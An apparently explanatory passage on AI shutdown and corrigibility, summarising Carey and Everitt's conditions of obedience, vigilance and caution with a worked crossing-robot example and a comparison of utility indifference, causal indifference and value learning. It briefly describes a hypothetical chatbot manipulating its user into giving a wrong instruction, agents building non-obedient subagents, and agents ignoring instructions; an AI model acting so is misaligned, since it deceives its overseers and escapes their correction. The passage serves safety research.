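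An agent can also shut down at the right times without being under human control. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The chatbot shuts down exactly when the user would benefit, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would leave them worse off than shutdown would. Carey and Everitt prove that this can't happen when obedience and vigilance both hold. The agent then leaves the human at least as well off as shutdown would, even if the human's values and behaviour change, provided the human stays vigilant.

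Vigilance depends on what the human knows. The crossing is worth 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. If stopping is worth 0, a supervisor who can't see the road expects an average of 1 from crossing and has no reason to stop the robot, so they count as vigilant. A supervisor who can see the road can stop the robot when crossing would be worth −6, which raises the average to 2.8. Both arrangements can meet the definition, so it doesn't by itself give the robot a reason to keep its supervisor informed.

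Carey and Everitt also compare methods for achieving control. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown, much as $h=2$ did in the example with traffic. But such an agent may fail to prepare for shutdown and may build other agents that don't obey. Causal indifference avoids that problem but doesn't ensure that the human is well informed. An agent that learns the human's values may ignore instructions if it starts with the wrong assumptions or the human is not very rational.

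They propose maximising the task reward with all three conditions as hard constraints. This succeeds whenever some policy meets the constraints, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's true values. As they point out, a designer who knew those values would have little need for instructions.

The builder of a crossing robot can still check part of this without a full account of the supervisor's values. The builder can test obedience by pressing the stop button in many situations. If the robot halts in the middle of the road, it is obedient but may not be cautious, and the builder can change the stop command so that the robot returns to the kerb before stopping.
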